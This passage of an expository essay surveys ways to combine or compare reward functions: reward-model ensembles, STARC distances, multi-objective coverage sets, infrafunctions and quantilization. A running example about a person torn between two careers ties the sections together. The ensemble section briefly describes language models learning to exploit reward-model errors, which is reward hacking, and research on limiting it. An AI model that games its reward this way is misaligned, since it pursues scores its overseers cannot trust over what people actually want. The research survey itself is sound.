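Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that "rewards need a reference point". They tried three: the robot's starting position, its average behaviour in the training environment, and a measure of the total reward available across all paths. Average behaviour worked best, though they expect the right choice to vary with the situation. The reference point fixes only the zero of the reward scale, while the unit comes from their model of Alice, in which she makes fewer mistakes when more reward is at stake.

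Adding mixtures of the candidates to the set would have made no difference, as is always true with maximin. But the robot did better when it took the lowest score at each step instead of once for the whole path. Taking it at each step has the same effect as adding functions to the set that follow one candidate on grass and another on lava.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so some researchers use an ensemble of several reward models.

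Reward models are usually trained so that the predicted probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 1 means a probability of about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. This fixes the unit but not the zero, because adding a constant to every reward for the same prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that if reward models have different constants, their minimum and median are "meaningless". They solve this with a small penalty that pulls the rewards for each pair of responses towards a sum of zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) similarly assumes that the average reward for each prompt is zero before taking the worst case. The mean doesn't need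 this correction, because the constants change it by the same amount for every response to a prompt.

The unit reflects how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much they care. If someone reversed a random quarter of people's answers, a well-fitted model would never predict a preference with more than 75% probability, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.1 units. That model would have less influence in an average with a model trained on the original answers, even though both came from the same people. Ana's friend could set a scale this way by asking how often each version of Ana would waver, but someone can waver between two careers because both matter enormously to her.

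In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for variance. They trained the five on the same data with different random seeds, and judged quality with a larger reward model. For each prompt, they generated up to 12,500 responses and kept the one with the highest combined score. All three rules improved on single reward models, by up to about 30% with accurate training labels and about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, however, selecting by the mean eventually lowered quality as the number of responses grew, while the other two rules avoided this decline.

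Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. In their ensembles of five, using the lowest score worked less well than using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain that using the lowest score means ignoring all the others, which can hurt when an ensemble is small or its members make similar errors.

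They also derive the mean and the minimum from a single formula. An imaginary adversary chooses a weighted average of the members' scores for a response and tries to make it as low as possible, but pays a cost for using unequal weights. A number β sets the size of the cost. If the members start with equal weights, the result is

−β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each member's score. For example, suppose eight of ten members give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1.

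| β | Combined score |
| --- | --- |
| very large | 0.6 (the mean) |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 |
| close to 0 | −1 (the lowest score) |

The mean minus variance/(2β) is a good approximation when β is large. But when β is 0.1, it gives −2.6, which is lower than any member's score.

The adversary can choose any mixture of the functions in the ensemble. If the penalty for unequal weights is large enough, it always chooses the even mixture. If there is no penalty, the rule is maximin, which judges each response by its lowest score from any one function, so allowing mixtures makes no difference. With a penalty in between, the adversary can choose a different mixture for each response, so the combined scores may not match those of any single mixture.

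No rule for combining scores helps when all the members of an ensemble make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training with their ensembles still led to summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy, and too long when it was general quality. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that estimating the risk from shared errors requires information from outside the ensemble. This matters for Ana's friend because mixtures preserve shared mistakes along with shared preferences.

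### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Other researchers put reward functions on a common scale without mixing them, to measure how far a learned reward function is from the true one. Comparing the raw values is misleading because multiplying a function by 100 moves it far from the original without changing any ranking. Two functions with tiny values can also be very close and still rank everything in opposite orders.

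*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) compares utility functions in three steps. It first removes differences that never affect how the functions rank policies (rules for choosing actions). It then divides each function by a measure of its size, and finally measures the distance between the results. One permitted measure of size is the gap between the values of the best and worst policies, which is the equal-range rule again. The distance is zero exactly when two functions rank all policies the same way. It also bounds, from above and below, the worst-case loss from using one function in place of the other.

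The experiments compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and loss was 0.856, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD. The choice of scale mattered, since changing how EPIC's method measured size and distance lowered its correlation from 0.778 to 0.052.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in any given environment, all the distances that meet their definition agree up to constant factors. This doesn't solve the problem of mixing, because even a modest change of scale can change the decision.

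We can apply the method to Ana's original choice by subtracting each function's mean and scaling the result to length 1. The distance between u and v is then about 1.99, where 2 would mean they were exactly opposed. Their even mixture is about 1.33 from each, so it doesn't approximate either closely.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends these measures with one for data that cover few of the possible moves between situations, and also proves a limit on the loss. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds distance measures most suitable when the true reward function is available for comparison.

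### Policies that are best for some weighting

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a system has a separate reward function for each goal. The operators of a reservoir, for example, may want to generate power, irrigate farms and prevent floods. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues object to engineers combining the goals in advance, because the engineers then have to guess which trade-offs other people would accept. An alternative is to find a set of good policies and let those people choose one.

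If the final choice will depend on a weighted sum of the goals, the system needs a *convex coverage set*. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines this as a set that contains at least one best policy for every possible weighting, and no policy that isn't best for some weighting. If we treat the reward functions as the members of a set, E-admissibility applied to that set's convex hull permits every policy in the coverage set. It may also permit others, because the coverage set can leave out some policies that tie for best.

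The survey describes a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner might prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two clients, even if it isn't best for any weighting. In a similar example, three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The third action isn't best under any mixture, but maximality permits it. The same is true of a part-time post worth only 1/3 to both versions of Ana.

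When a system can choose between policies at random, leaving out such a compromise does no harm. An even chance of the first two actions gives an expected reward of 1.5 for each goal, compared with 1 for the compromise. A system that acts repeatedly can also do better without randomness by alternating between the two actions, provided it doesn't discount later rewards too heavily. The friend can't alternate if Ana has to commit to one career.

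The survey concludes that the convex coverage set is enough if the final choice uses a weighted sum or if random policies are acceptable. Otherwise, the system may need a *Pareto coverage set*, which also represents compromises like (1, 1), provided no available policy is at least as good for every goal and better for one. The survey notes that choosing a policy by coin toss may be inappropriate when the policy determines a patient's treatment. The same might be true of Ana's career.

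*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that recent work still relies heavily on weighted sums. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends them by citing a proof that, if policies can be random, every Pareto-optimal result is best under some weighting. But other results may tie with it under that weighting, since no weighted sum ranks a coin toss above both of its possible results. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) finds that weighted sums recover only the corners of the set of possible results, and develops a method that covers the points between them more evenly. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, with two goals, a random choice between at most two non-random policies is enough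 to reach such a point.

If the system can't randomize, it can choose the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result is smallest. This rule resembles minimax regret and can select a part-time post worth only 0.4 to both versions of Ana. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smoothed form of the rule works better than weighted sums when compromises fall below the line between other options, but still has trouble when the possible results have gaps.

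A complete convex coverage set doesn't depend on the scale of each goal, for the same reason that the full hull of u and v doesn't. But the result of a search that tries only some weights can depend on scale. If we try weights on u of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the part-time post comes first at 0.5. If we multiply v by 100, the post comes first only when the weight on u is between about 0.985 and 0.993, so the same search misses it.

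*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) studies a case closer to Ana's, in which one person has several priorities and an algorithm estimates the weight of each. If the errors in the estimated weights add up to at most ε, acting on those weights loses at most 2ε in total utility. This guarantee assumes that the priorities are already on a common scale and that the person has a correct set of weights, neither of which Ana's friend can assume.

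### Infrafunctions

The Alignment Forum post *infrafunctions and robust optimization* explains that an infrafunction scores a lottery by its lowest expected utility across a closed convex set of utility functions. *Infrafunctions Proofs* confirms that an infrafunction can rank a coin toss above both of its possible results, which no ordinary utility function can do. If the set consists of u, v and their mixtures, the research post and the clinic both score 0, a coin toss between them scores 0.5, and the part-time post scores 0.6. If the part-time post scored only 0.4, the coin toss would rank first.

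The post proves that these sets correspond to *concave* functions on lotteries, meaning that a random choice between two lotteries scores at least the weighted average of their scores. To make the correspondence exact, each set must also include every continuous function that is at least as high everywhere as one of its members. Adding these functions never changes the lowest score, and neither does adding mixtures. Like Dubra and colleagues' theorem, this one uses a convex set but gives no reason to think that every mixture is a plausible account of what someone wants.

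One application is *quantilization*, in which an agent picks randomly from, say, the top 1% of a reference distribution of actions instead of choosing the highest-scoring action. This is the best policy if the agent's utility function may be wrong by up to a certain average amount across the reference distribution. The errors could be concentrated on the few actions that look best, so choosing randomly among more actions is safer. The candidate functions share a scale because they are all possible corrections of one original function. The functions u and v, which describe two versions of Ana, have no such original to give them a common scale.

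A commenter on the post agrees with the mathematics but interprets a concave function as a capacity for compromise, because someone with a 50% chance of getting what they want receives at least half of its value. The commenter combines two functions u and v with the geometric mean, the square root of their product. The best lottery is then the Nash bargaining solution, a standard proposal for how two parties should reach an agreement.

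This method gives the part-time post a score of 0.6, the coin toss 0.5 and the full-time jobs 0. Multiplying v by 10 multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The friend can also combine u and v first and add a third extrapolation later. The combined result doesn't need stretching, and the order doesn't affect the choice.

But the geometric mean requires a common zero. If we add 1 to v, the research post scores 1, the part-time post about 0.98 and the clinic 0, so the research post comes first of the three. In bargaining, the zero is usually what each party gets if they fail to agree. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* worries that this choice of zero rewards whoever minds failure least. Suppose the friend takes giving up work as the zero. If the clinic Ana minded giving up work less, her gains from the part-time post and the clinic would shrink by the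 same amount, making the part-time post less attractive relative to the clinic when the two versions bargain.
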